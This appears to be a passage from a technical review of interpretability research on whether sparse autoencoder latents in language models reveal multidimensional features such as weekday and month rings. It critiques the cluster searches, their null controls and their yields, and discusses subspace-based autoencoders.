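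This cluster is the paper's best case, but it provides little evidence for a second dimension. Its corners are supposed to represent the third, first and second person. Levinson calls the second-person corner a phantom because the judge could hardly recognise its typical text even without steering, although 78% of the near-corner examples belong to it. Steering worked along the single line between the first and third person. In the interior, where a real mixture should show most clearly, the coordinates predicted nothing, with an average R² of −0.003 against 0.093 for the best latent. These results would fit a one-dimensional feature for first versus third person, together with a default state.

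### The null clusters

Levinson also ran null clusters, which were random groups of latents with the same distribution of sizes as the real clusters, through the same process. The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B did not include this check. Three null clusters passed the geometric screening, compared with 13 real ones. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the real ones would occur about 1% of the time. The screening therefore seems to pick up something in the real clusters, but chance could account for a few of the 13, since three null clusters also passed.

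The paper is inconsistent about whether any null cluster passed the prediction test. According to the abstract and the main text, none passed in either version. According to the caption of the results table, one passed in the interior. The caption refers the reader to the text, which mentions no such case. The rows of the table match the text, with all three null clusters winning on none of the tokens in the interior.

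Levinson calls the five-to-zero contrast the central result. Even if the text is right that no null cluster passed, three null clusters are too few to show much. Five of the 16 clusters passed, and if chance alone decided which five, all three null clusters would fail 29% of the time. If the caption is right, one of the three null clusters passed, compared with five of the 13 real ones, and the difference nearly disappears. The groups are also only loosely matched in size, since the null clusters have 17, 47 and 51 latents and the largest real candidate has 26. Steering doesn't separate the groups either, because the null clusters' scores, which range from 0.150 to 0.358, overlap with those of nearly all the real clusters.

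### Grouping by co-occurrence and by density

Latents can also be grouped by whether they are active on the same tokens, rather than by whether their decoder directions are similar. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, a smaller relative of the model that Levinson studied, in work from a 2024 summer research programme. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

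The weekdays appeared again in layer 0 of GPT-2, as a cluster of eight latents. Seven of them each respond to a different day. The eighth is active when the day's name has no space in front of it, and it moves those tokens onto a second ring inside the one formed by the other weekday tokens. The eighth latent probably made the cluster detectable, because each of the seven day latents co-occurs with it. The day latents respond to different tokens, so they have little reason to co-occur with each other. The months formed a similar ring in the same layer, but the cluster left out May, whose latent had no strong links to the others.

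Their other examples are less like rings. In Gemma-2-2b, a cluster for the word "of" has latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the latents for "some of" and "all of" are active together, the text reads "many of", "most of" or "almost all of", depending on which latent is stronger. The cluster seems to represent quantities on a continuous scale. In GPT-2, five latents together track how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address. Clarke and colleagues didn't test any of these for irreducibility, and a scale from "some" to "all" could be one-dimensional.

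They present selected cases and don't give the total number of clusters they inspected. In Gemma-2-2b they looked only at clusters of five to seven latents. They found that most latents are not in any cluster, and that clusters become fewer and smaller as the autoencoder grows. For layer 8 of GPT-2 they compared autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 latents. The number of clusters therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder as well as on the model.

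Density clustering is stricter, because it forms a cluster only where many directions lie close together and labels everything else as noise. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post signed "Team Steer", applied it to every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. The method labelled more than 90% of the latents in every Gemma layer as noise, and even the best GPT-2 layer had only about 35% of its latents in clusters. One cluster in layer 5 contained the weekdays plus a latent for "Yesterday", and a plot of its directions showed the familiar ring. Another, in layer 0, had 17 latents for north, south, east and west and their variants. The compass points are a natural candidate for a circle, but the post gives only the labels of these latents, not their arrangement.

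Clusters can also be real without being multidimensional features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) sorted the latents of a Gemma-2-2b autoencoder into two or three groups, based on which latents were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens. One group corresponded to code and mathematics. Latents in the same group also had far more similar decoder directions than expected by chance. But a group of thousands of latents corresponds to a subject area, not a feature. Li and colleagues also looked for small regular shapes, such as the parallelogram formed by "man, woman, king, queen", but their first search of the latents found mostly noise.

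### What the yields amount to

The table collects the counts. It leaves out the grouping by subject area, which was not a search for individual features.

| Search | Layer | Latents | Clusters | Examined | Found | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 7 | about 25,000 | 1,000 | about 500 by eye, all 1,000 by score | 3 | a clear ring in a plot |
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 8 | 65,536 | about 2,700 | about 2,000 by eye | 2 | a clear ring in a plot |
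| Levinson, Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 16,384 | 512 and 768 | 13 after screening | 5, of which 1 also by steering | coordinates predict better than the best latent |
| Clarke and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 0 and 8 | up to 49,152 | no total given | no total given | selected cases, including 2 rings | an interpretable plot |
| Clarke and colleagues, Gemma-2-2b | 0, 12, 18, 21 | about 16,000 | no total given | clusters of 5 to 7 latents | selected cases | an interpretable plot |
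| *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective*, GPT-2 small | all | about 25,000 | at most 35% of latents in clusters | no total given | 1 ring | an interpretable cluster |
| *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective*, Gemma-2-2b | all | about 16,000 | under 10% of latents in clusters | no total given | none reported | an interpretable cluster |

Only the first three rows give enough information to calculate a rate. In GPT-2, 0.6% of the inspected clusters were clear rings, and in Mistral 7B, 0.1% were. The Gemma-2-9B search gives three different rates, depending on the criterion and the denominator. Five of the 1,280 clusters passed the prediction test (0.4%), and steering also supported one of them (0.08%). The five are 38% of the 13 clusters that survived screening.

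The searches found so few features that chance alone could produce large differences in the rates. GPT-2's rate is six times Mistral's, but if the true rates were equal, GPT-2's 500 clusters would still contain at least three of the five rings about 6% of the time. The rows are also not independent, because the weekdays in GPT-2 account for three entries, at layers 7, 0 and 5, and all three searches used autoencoders that Bloom had trained. The newest models in the table date from 2024.

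The denominators also depend partly on the researchers' choices. Engels and colleagues set the number of GPT-2 clusters to 1,000. If they had chosen 2,000 and found the same three rings, the rate over all clusters would have halved even though the model was the same. In Levinson's search, four of the five successful clusters came from the run with 512 clusters and only one from the run with 768. A feature that belongs to the model should ideally appear in both runs, though the number of clusters that works best for one feature may be too small or too large for another.

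The criteria differ even more than the denominators. A screen for triangles may miss rings, just as a person looking for rings would probably pass over a filled triangle. None of the 13 candidates in Gemma-2-9B concerns weekdays or months, the two features that turned up most reliably elsewhere. Layer 20 of that model may have no calendar rings, or the screen may be unable to detect them. Running the screen on GPT-2, which is known to have these rings, would show whether it can detect them.

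To estimate how many features exist from any of these rates, we would need to know what fraction of the real ones a search detects. The GPT-2 search found three rings, but if it recognised only one in ten, the clusters it covered contained thirty. Nobody has measured that fraction for these searches in a trained language model. The artificial trials had perfect results, but they involved two circles in one case and five hidden processes in the other, all built in by the researchers.

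## Why might cluster searches miss features?

A cluster search can find a multidimensional feature only if the autoencoder learns enough latents for it and the grouping rule puts those latents in the same cluster. Either step can fail even when the feature is present in the model's activations. For a circular feature, simple geometry shows when these steps fail.

### What an autoencoder does with a circle

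Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. With two latents, the autoencoder had to keep both active at every point. Activations cannot be negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, and the autoencoder used its constant offset to shift the reconstructed circle back to the origin. With ten latents, the offset stayed near zero. The latents spread out around the circle, and only some were active at any one point. Rotating all ten directions together would have worked equally well, so the exact position of each latent was arbitrary.

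Ten latents are more than exact reconstruction requires. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other are enough, because every point on the circle lies between two of them. The extra latents come from the sparsity penalty, which in its common L1 form penalizes the sum of the activations. On a circle of radius 1, that sum is 1 for a point along a latent's direction. With three latents, it is 2 for a point midway between two of them, because both must be at full strength. With *n* evenly spaced latents and exact reconstruction, the average sum is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.65 for three latents, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Each extra latent lowers the average penalty by less than the one before.

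Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this. Suppose an autoencoder has two perpendicular latents that span the plane and can take negative activations. An L1 penalty of strength λ shrinks both activations by λ, which leaves an error of length λ√2 pointing diagonally between the two directions. For each unit of activation, a third latent on that diagonal would reduce the reconstruction loss at a rate of λ√2 and add only λ to the penalty. Adding it therefore lowers the total loss, even though the first two latents could already reconstruct every point in the plane. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input, and it doesn't cover autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active.

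Their covering bound concerns a stricter limit, in which at most *k* latents may be active for one feature. If the feature has *d* dimensions, its values have length *t* and the permitted error is ε, the number of directions needed is at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

whenever *k* is smaller than *d*. The constant C depends on *d*, *k* and how much of the sphere the feature fills, so the bound gives a rate of growth and not an actual count. With one active latent, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by 10 for a plane and by 100 for a three-dimensional feature. Once *k* reaches *d*, the growth stops and *d* directions are enough.

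If a feature is a circle, only one latent may be active at a time, and the error may be up to 10% of the radius, each latent can represent points within 5.7 degrees of its direction, because the sine of 5.7 degrees is 0.1. Each latent therefore covers 11.5 degrees, and covering the whole circle takes 32 latents. (The bound allows negative coefficients, which let each latent also represent points on the opposite side, so 16 would be enough.) If two latents may be active at a time, three are enough to represent every point without error.

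Real autoencoders limit the number of active latents per token, not per feature, so how many a feature gets depends on what else is in the text. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations with known subspaces. They counted the latents that supplied 90% of the squared length of the reconstruction within a feature's subspace. With a limit of 64 active latents per token, a 16-dimensional feature used about 32. With a limit of 32, it used 647. A four-dimensional feature used about eight in both cases. A tight limit can therefore spread large features across many latents while small ones still use only a few.

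### When the pieces form a cluster

Neighbours among the 32 latents are 11.25 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a cosine search would easily group them. The three latents spaced 120 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with each other, so the search would treat them as unrelated, although they reconstruct the circle better than the 32 do.

The search in Mistral 7B dropped links between latents with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees. Latents spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin therefore form a cluster only if there are at least six of them. With five, the cosine similarity between neighbours is 0.31, so none of them are linked.

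Real features can be easier to find, because their circles may sit some distance from the origin, as the weekday circle does along its intensity direction. If each latent points at its place on such a circle, all of them share a common component. For a shared component of length *m*, a circle of radius *r* and two latents an angle φ apart, the cosine is

(m² + r² cos φ) / (m² + r²)

The table gives its value for neighbouring latents.

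| Evenly spaced latents | No offset | Offset equal to the radius | Offset 1.5 times the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The minimum is six latents without an offset, four with an offset equal to the radius, and three with an offset of at least 1.41 times the radius. Seven latents, one for each weekday, would pass even without an offset.

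A shared offset can also merge separate features. Suppose weekdays and months lie on circles of equal radius in perpendicular planes, and both circles are offset from the origin by one radius along a shared "calendar" direction. A weekday latent and a month latent then have a cosine of 0.50, just enough for a link. The Mistral search partly avoided this by keeping only each latent's links to its two most similar latents. That works when a circle has more than four latents, because the nearest ones then belong to the same circle. With three latents per circle, each would be more similar to the latents of the other circle than to those of its own.

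### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents, no more than the manifold's number of ambient dimensions, spans the manifold's subspace and reconstructs every point on the manifold. The other two are forms of tiling. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch, with little overlap. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, which means that many latents redundantly cover the same region.

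| | Latents in the whole group | Active at one point | Which latents occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about the ambient dimension | nearly the whole group | all of them |
| Shattering | many | one or very few | almost none |
| Dilution | many | a small, shifting subset | those for nearby positions |

Bhalla and colleagues proved that compact capture is possible under certain conditions, one of which is that every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1), where *k* is the ambient dimension. This limit is 1/3 for a plane and lower for anything larger. No pair would then reach the 0.5 that the Mistral search required, so that search would return no clusters. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proof assumes an idealised way of choosing the activations. The Mistral search did return clusters, so its autoencoder doesn't meet the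 conditions.

Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used five architectures, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Of the 25 autoencoders they list, 16 explain more than 85% of the variance in the activations, their cutoff for analysis. For each of several known concepts, they picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an autoencoder captured a circle compactly, about two latents would be enough. The explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the ambient dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime, but the published curve averages over concepts and architectures, so it could obscure a few cases of compact capture.

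Latents don't always divide a curve into neighbouring stretches. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A last-digit latent is active at points spread along the curve, and there is no particular reason to expect its direction to resemble that of a decade latent. A search based on cosine similarity could put the two kinds in different clusters and show only part of the structure of the years.

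Dilution can also make the two-link rule split a circle into pieces. Suppose an autoencoder learns three nearly identical latents for every position on the circle. Each latent's two most similar latents are then its near-copies, so no link leads to the next position and the circle breaks into separate groups of three. It would stay whole if each position had only one latent. The weekday cluster in Mistral 7B did not break up this way, but Engels and colleagues did not check any other cluster.

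Bhalla and colleagues also compared autoencoders with one another. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but on points from a known manifold, each autoencoder's latents taken together gave coordinates very similar to those from the others. A cluster may therefore be missing from one autoencoder because of how that autoencoder happened to divide the manifold, even if the model has the feature. Searching several autoencoders for the same layer would help to distinguish these cases from ones where the feature is absent.

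### Comparing ways to group latents

If decoder directions are unreliable, activations might be a better guide. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents:

- the cosine between their decoder directions
- how often one is active when the other is
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they are active together with what chance would give
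- the coupling between them in an Ising model, which the next few paragraphs explain

The paper tested whether each measure separated nine latents into the right groups, using the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and the frequency of joint activity did so most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation failed, and the paper doesn't classify pointwise mutual information as a success or a failure.

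The test covers only nine latents, with nine pairs that belong together, and it may be unfair to cosine similarity. If the researchers picked each group's three latents with the one-at-a-time procedure described above, each pick favoured a direction that the earlier picks had left unexplained, which tends to select latents at wide angles to each other. The three may therefore point in dissimilar directions even if neighbouring latents on a ring have similar ones. This makes the test better evidence that cosine similarity can miss a group's most important members than that it fails to find groups at all.

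Joint activity has the opposite weakness. It can't be used to group the latents in a cleanly shattered ring, because they are never active together. The seven day-of-the-week latents that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 were almost never active together.

The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, can use both joint activity and its absence. It records each latent as on (s = +1) or off (s = −1) and gives each pattern of latents a probability proportional to

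exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The term *h* accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The coupling *J* measures how strongly two latents are associated after accounting for all the others, and it is zero if no association remains. Couplings within a group should be positive under compact capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues fitted the model by predicting each latent's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that keeps most couplings at zero. They then looked for communities, which are groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, and checked whether each community's activations lay in a few dimensions.

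Detecting negative couplings takes a lot of text because most latents are rare, so even unrelated pairs are seldom active together. In an autoencoder with 32,768 latents of which 64 are active per token, the average latent is active on one token in 512. Two unrelated latents with that frequency would coincide about four times in a million tokens, so finding no coincidences would be some evidence of a negative coupling. Two latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide by chance once in 100 million tokens. In 300 million tokens, they would be expected to coincide three times, and there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no coincidences even if they were unrelated. That is far too weak a signal when there are about 537 million pairs to examine. The method is therefore least able to find shattered features when they are rare.

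Dilution is a further problem. According to the appendix, compact capture and shattering should both produce well-defined communities, but dilution should not. Bhalla and colleagues place current autoencoders in the dilution category. They describe this kind of grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make it harder to see which latents are active together.

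They applied it to one of the Llama autoencoders and report that temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate communities. They also describe a new community, which tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text expresses. A search for weekdays or months would not have found it, so the method can find structure that nobody had chosen to look for.

These results don't provide a yield to compare with those of the cosine searches, because neither the main text nor the appendices give the total number of communities. The paper names three of its nine known concepts as recovered and doesn't report on the other six. The communities also weren't tested for irreducibility. The paper's list describes temperature as a line and political bias as one-dimensional, and the amount of measurement error could be one-dimensional too.

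### Latents spent on common manifolds

Tiling could also hide features unrelated to the tiled manifold. An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so the ones it uses to tile a common curve can't be used for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how serious this could become as autoencoders grow in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

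They model training as dividing an autoencoder's latents among features. If feature *i* is active on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), and the best autoencoder divides its latents to minimize this sum. If every feature needs exactly one latent, the autoencoder learns the most frequent features first, and doubling its size doubles the number of features it finds. If the features are manifolds, adding a second or even a hundredth latent to a common feature can lower the loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

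The number of features an autoencoder finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, tiling a feature with more latents soon reduces the loss less than finding a new feature would, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single latent. When β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

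It is uncertain whether real autoencoders behave like this because neither rate is known. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial spheres. Spheres with six to eight dimensions could take up at least 10,000 latents with the loss still falling, and β was about 0.05. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models by how often they were active. The frequencies fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, which they interpreted as an α between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these slopes would make α negative and put both autoencoders in the harmless regime. They also caution that latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies because tiling changes the relation between them.

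Their strongest evidence against the harmful regime comes from spheres whose points vary in distance from the centre, as the weekday activations do. On these, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because an autoencoder decides whether a latent is active by comparing the activation's component in one direction with a fixed threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A latent therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every radius. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that extra latents help does not conflict with this, because it lets the latents take whatever values are best.

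If real manifolds behave like these spheres, that would be good for autoencoders, but cosine searches could miss the manifolds. A circle centred on the origin would get four latents, two for each axis. Neighbouring latents would have a cosine of 0 and opposite latents a cosine of −1, so the Mistral search would link none of them.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in a real model, Gemma-2-2b. If many latents covered one curve, each would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Latents were more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but very high similarity was rare. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the autoencoder they examined more closely, each such neighbour was dead, meaning it never activated in over 250 million tokens. If 26 or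 more latents evenly covered a circle, neighbouring latents would have a cosine similarity above 0.97, so finely tiled circles seem to be scarce in that layer. Higher-dimensional surfaces could still take up many latents, because those latents can spread out at wider angles.

The Llama results don't fit either toy case neatly, because the concepts used more latents than a basis would need. Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real autoencoders are in.

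### Rare features

Even without wasteful tiling, an autoencoder tends to learn frequent features before rare ones. This affects multidimensional features more than others, because a single latent doesn't show a ring. Suppose an autoencoder learns each weekday as a separate feature, with a seventh of the frequency of weekdays as a whole. If frequencies follow the power law above with α = 0.5, the autoencoder must be about 3.7 times as large to learn all seven features as to learn a single latent for "some weekday". An autoencoder of intermediate size would have only the single latent, from which no clustering method could recover the ring.

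One could test this by searching progressively larger autoencoders for the same layer and counting how many new rings appear. Clarke and colleagues varied the size for GPT-2, but they counted clusters formed by joint activity, not rings. Olah's guess about how many features remain to be found doesn't distinguish lines from planes. The number of multidimensional features that cluster searches miss is therefore unknown.

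### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

A cluster search works only with the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. Researchers call the rest the "dark matter" of interpretability, and regrouping the latents can't recover it.

The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained leave between 4% and 16% of the variance in activations unexplained. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how much worse GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation at layer 7. With conventional autoencoders, the reconstruction preserved 99.6% to 99.7% of the benefit of the original activation over setting it to zero, so the part of the activation that the autoencoders miss matters little for average prediction.

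The variance these autoencoders leave unexplained is weak evidence about how many features are missing. Suppose 100 features of equal strength are active on each token. A feature active on one token in 10,000 then accounts for about a millionth of the total variance, so an unexplained 14% could contain about 140,000 such features. It could equally consist of noise, or of small errors in features the autoencoder has already learned. A 10% error on a circle, as in the example with 32 latents, leaves at most 1% of its variance unexplained without hiding the circle. Variance alone can't show how much of the remainder consists of multidimensional features.

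### Single layers

Engels and colleagues clustered only one layer of each model (layer 8 in Mistral 7B). When they plotted activations from calendar questions directly, the circles for weekdays and months were visible at many, but not all, layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A search of only one layer can therefore miss even these standard examples.

For questions such as which day falls two days after Monday, Mistral represents the *answer* as a circle at layer 25, on the last token of the question, which is not the name of a day. A search at layer 8 would be unlikely to reveal this circle. It did not appear in the leading principal components either, because the starting day and the number of days dominated them. It became clear only after researchers used regression to subtract what those two quantities could separately predict.

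A search of ordinary text might miss this circle even at the right layer, because few passages involve calendar arithmetic. The density search by "Team Steer" covered every layer of two models, but it did not test for irreducibility, so it gives no estimate of how many features a single-layer search misses.

### Inspection by eye

In the last step, someone has to recognise a shape in a plot. Engels and colleagues plotted the GPT-2 clusters on their first four principal components, so a ring that lay mainly in the fifth and sixth components would not have shown up. Some shapes are also harder to recognise than others. Seven labelled clumps in calendar order are easy to spot, but a curved surface whose positions depend on the wider context may look like a shapeless cloud, especially if the plot's colours mark individual words.

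A search could also group the right latents but plot them poorly. Engels and colleagues rebuilt each activation from only the latents in one cluster, a partial reconstruction that breaks a smooth curve into straight pieces. Bhalla and colleagues compared four views of small groups of latents for days and colours. The most faithful view projected onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions instead of using the latents' activation strengths. With only three latents per concept, it recovered the continuous shape better than the partial reconstruction did.

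The researchers could have missed features in the clusters they did not inspect, about 500 in GPT-2 and about 700 in Mistral. If these contained rings at the same rate as the inspected ones, they would add about three rings in GPT-2 and fewer than one in Mistral. The researchers may also have looked at some features without recognising them, for instance among the unexplained clusters near the top of the GPT-2 ranking, but the number is unknown.

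## What do methods that learn subspaces directly find?

A cluster search has to reassemble features that an autoencoder has already split up. An alternative is to train an autoencoder whose units are small subspaces, so that one unit can represent a whole ring. Several methods do this, and they find rings. They are much less informative about how many features need more than one dimension, because the designer gives every unit several dimensions in advance, and units tend to use the dimensions they have.

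### Groups of directions as units

The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi divides its dictionary into groups of r directions. For an activation x, group k computes a list of r coordinates, aₖ = Eₖx. The autoencoder keeps the few groups whose lists have the greatest length as vectors, sets the others to zero and adds up the rest:

x ≈ D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + …

The columns of the matrix Dₖ are the directions of group k. Sparsity applies only to the choice of groups. Once a group is active, its coordinates can take any values, positive or negative, so a single group can represent every point on a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if an activation contains only one feature, the best solution puts the whole feature into one group.

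They trained 4,096 groups of eight directions on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They used groups of six for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 4,096 groups in the main comparison.

### What the groups contain

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi used the same rule to pick the conventional autoencoder's 77 latents for months and their own 8 groups. Each latent or group had to be active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens.

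The eight groups contain eight directions each, or 64 in total, only 13 fewer than the 77 latents in the conventional autoencoder. The conventional autoencoder also had twice as many directions overall, so the months took up 0.12% of its dictionary, compared with 0.20% of the grouped one. The grouped autoencoder did organise the months better. Its two dominant groups supplied 67% of the activity of the eight, while the 12 dominant latents in the conventional autoencoder supplied 28% of the activity of the 77.

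In GPT-2, one group of six directions responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues found separate circles for weekdays, months and years in the same layer. A single token is rarely both a weekday and a month, so under their definition this group is probably a mixture of several features. Dalili and Mahdavi plotted the months in this group by fitting a linear map that sends the twelve monthly averages as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. The plot shows a circle, but with six coordinates and only twelve points, such a fit would capture about half the variance even if the averages were random.

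Dalili and Mahdavi's other examples look more like families of categories than curves. One GPT-2 group has separate clusters for sports, championships and awards. A Mistral group responds to place names, with cities and countries in different regions of the plot. If the clusters in a group lie on separate axes, the group would be a mixture, like the breeds of dog. Dalili and Mahdavi did not compute the separability and mixture indices for these groups. The indices would apply unchanged, because a group's output has the same form as an activation rebuilt from a cluster of latents.

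The main evaluation of the groups measured absorption, in which a latent for a general category often fails to activate on some members because more specific latents activate instead. For ten families of concepts in GPT-2, with 4 to 16 members each, mean absorption was 23.9% with groups and 46.4% with the best conventional autoencoder. Lower absorption is useful for interpretation, but it doesn't show that the families are multidimensional features. A group with separate axes for poodles, beagles and boxers would also respond to every dog and score just as well.

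Groups were also better for predicting *which* member of a family is present. A classifier using one group of six coordinates was correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for one using up to six latents from the best conventional autoencoder. With up to 24 coordinates, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%. Groups therefore collect the information about a family in one place, whether or not it could be split into independent parts.

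Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral 7B, using prompts that repeat a sentence and stop just before the month, such as "The contract ends in May. The contract ends in". Removing the month group's eight-dimensional subspace at the first month name lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When an unrelated noun replaced the first month, adding twice the group's average vector for months raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%.

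The model clearly uses this subspace. However, the measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve months, so it tests only whether the subspace encodes that a month comes next, which a single direction could do. In a separate experiment, moving activations around the ring changed the model's calendar predictions, which is better evidence for a second dimension.

### How many dimensions does a group use?

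Giving each group six coordinates partly determines how many dimensions it will span. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and an extra coordinate nearly always improves reconstruction slightly, even if only by fitting noise or part of another feature. A group that spans six dimensions is therefore weak evidence for a six-dimensional feature. The evidence would be stronger if groups could shrink to one dimension and did so for one-dimensional features.

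Dalili and Mahdavi tried to make groups shrink by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ (‖D₁E₁‖ + ‖D₂E₂‖ + …)

Here ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. A simple calculation shows what the penalty does. Suppose a group can treat each direction separately and reproduces one of them at strength σ. If *m* is the mean square of the activation along that direction, counting tokens on which the group is inactive as zero, then this direction adds

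(1 − σ)²m + λσ

to the loss. The best strength is σ = 1 − λ/2m if *m* is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The penalty thus removes any direction whose mean square is below λ/2.

Because *m* is an average over all tokens, the cutoff depends on how common the feature is, so even a complete list of ranks would partly measure frequency. If a feature is active on a tenth as many tokens, its mean square while active must be ten times as large for the same direction to survive. A flattened ring that keeps two dimensions when it is common could therefore keep only one when it is rare. A common line could also keep spare directions that fit other features.

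To test the penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi built artificial activations from 128 features, each with one to eight dimensions, and made eight features active at a time. They trained 128 groups of ten directions and defined a group's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 90% of the total for that group.

| Dimensions of the planted feature | Effective rank without the penalty | Effective rank with the penalty |
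|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The penalty helps, but not enough. A group that represents a line still has an effective rank of about four, so in this test a rank of four could mean that the feature had four dimensions or only one. Spare capacity is a likely reason. If all eight sizes are equally common, eight active features need 36 coordinates on average, but eight active groups supply 80.

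The coefficient λ was 300 in this artificial test and 0.5 in the main GPT-2 comparison. The two values aren't directly comparable because the scale of the activations may differ, but they don't justify assuming that the smaller coefficient shrinks groups in GPT-2 any better than the larger one did in the test.

Counting multidimensional features in a real model would most require the distribution of ranks, which Dalili and Mahdavi do not give for either model. They do provide indirect evidence. For the 500 most active groups in one GPT-2 autoencoder, they found the directions that hold 90% of each group's output variance, then measured how closely any direction from one group could align with any direction from another. The median of this largest cosine was 0.131. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random lines have a median cosine of about 0.02, while random five-dimensional subspaces reach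 about 0.13. If the groups were randomly oriented, this would suggest that a typical group uses around five of its six dimensions. Real groups are not randomly oriented, and crowding into one part of the space would raise the overlap, so the true number could well be lower. The result is still consistent with groups using most of their dimensions.

### Are the extra dimensions worth their cost?

If many features need several dimensions, an autoencoder should benefit more from units with several coordinates than from spending the same resources on single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on GPT-2 by varying the number of directions per group while keeping the dictionary at 12,288 directions. Each score below is the share of the original activation's benefit for prediction that its reconstruction preserves. The first row is a conventional autoencoder.

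| Directions per unit | Units in the dictionary | Score with 120 active coordinates | Score with 30 active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,288 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 6,144 | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 98.5% | not tested |
| 8 | 1,536 | 98.4% | 99.3% |

With the number of active coordinates fixed, performance falls steadily as units get wider. This is partly because a conventional autoencoder can choose any 120 latents, while a grouped one has to choose them in bundles. The decline therefore doesn't rule out multidimensional features, but it means that many bundled coordinates contribute less than freely chosen ones would.

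The last column is a fairer test of groups because it allows wider units more active coordinates. Going from one direction per unit to four quadruples the number of active coordinates and raises the score from 98.7% to 98.8%. If most of the features that matter for prediction had four dimensions, the gain would probably be larger. But the wider version also has only a quarter as many units, so it can distinguish fewer features, which could hide a real benefit of using wider units.

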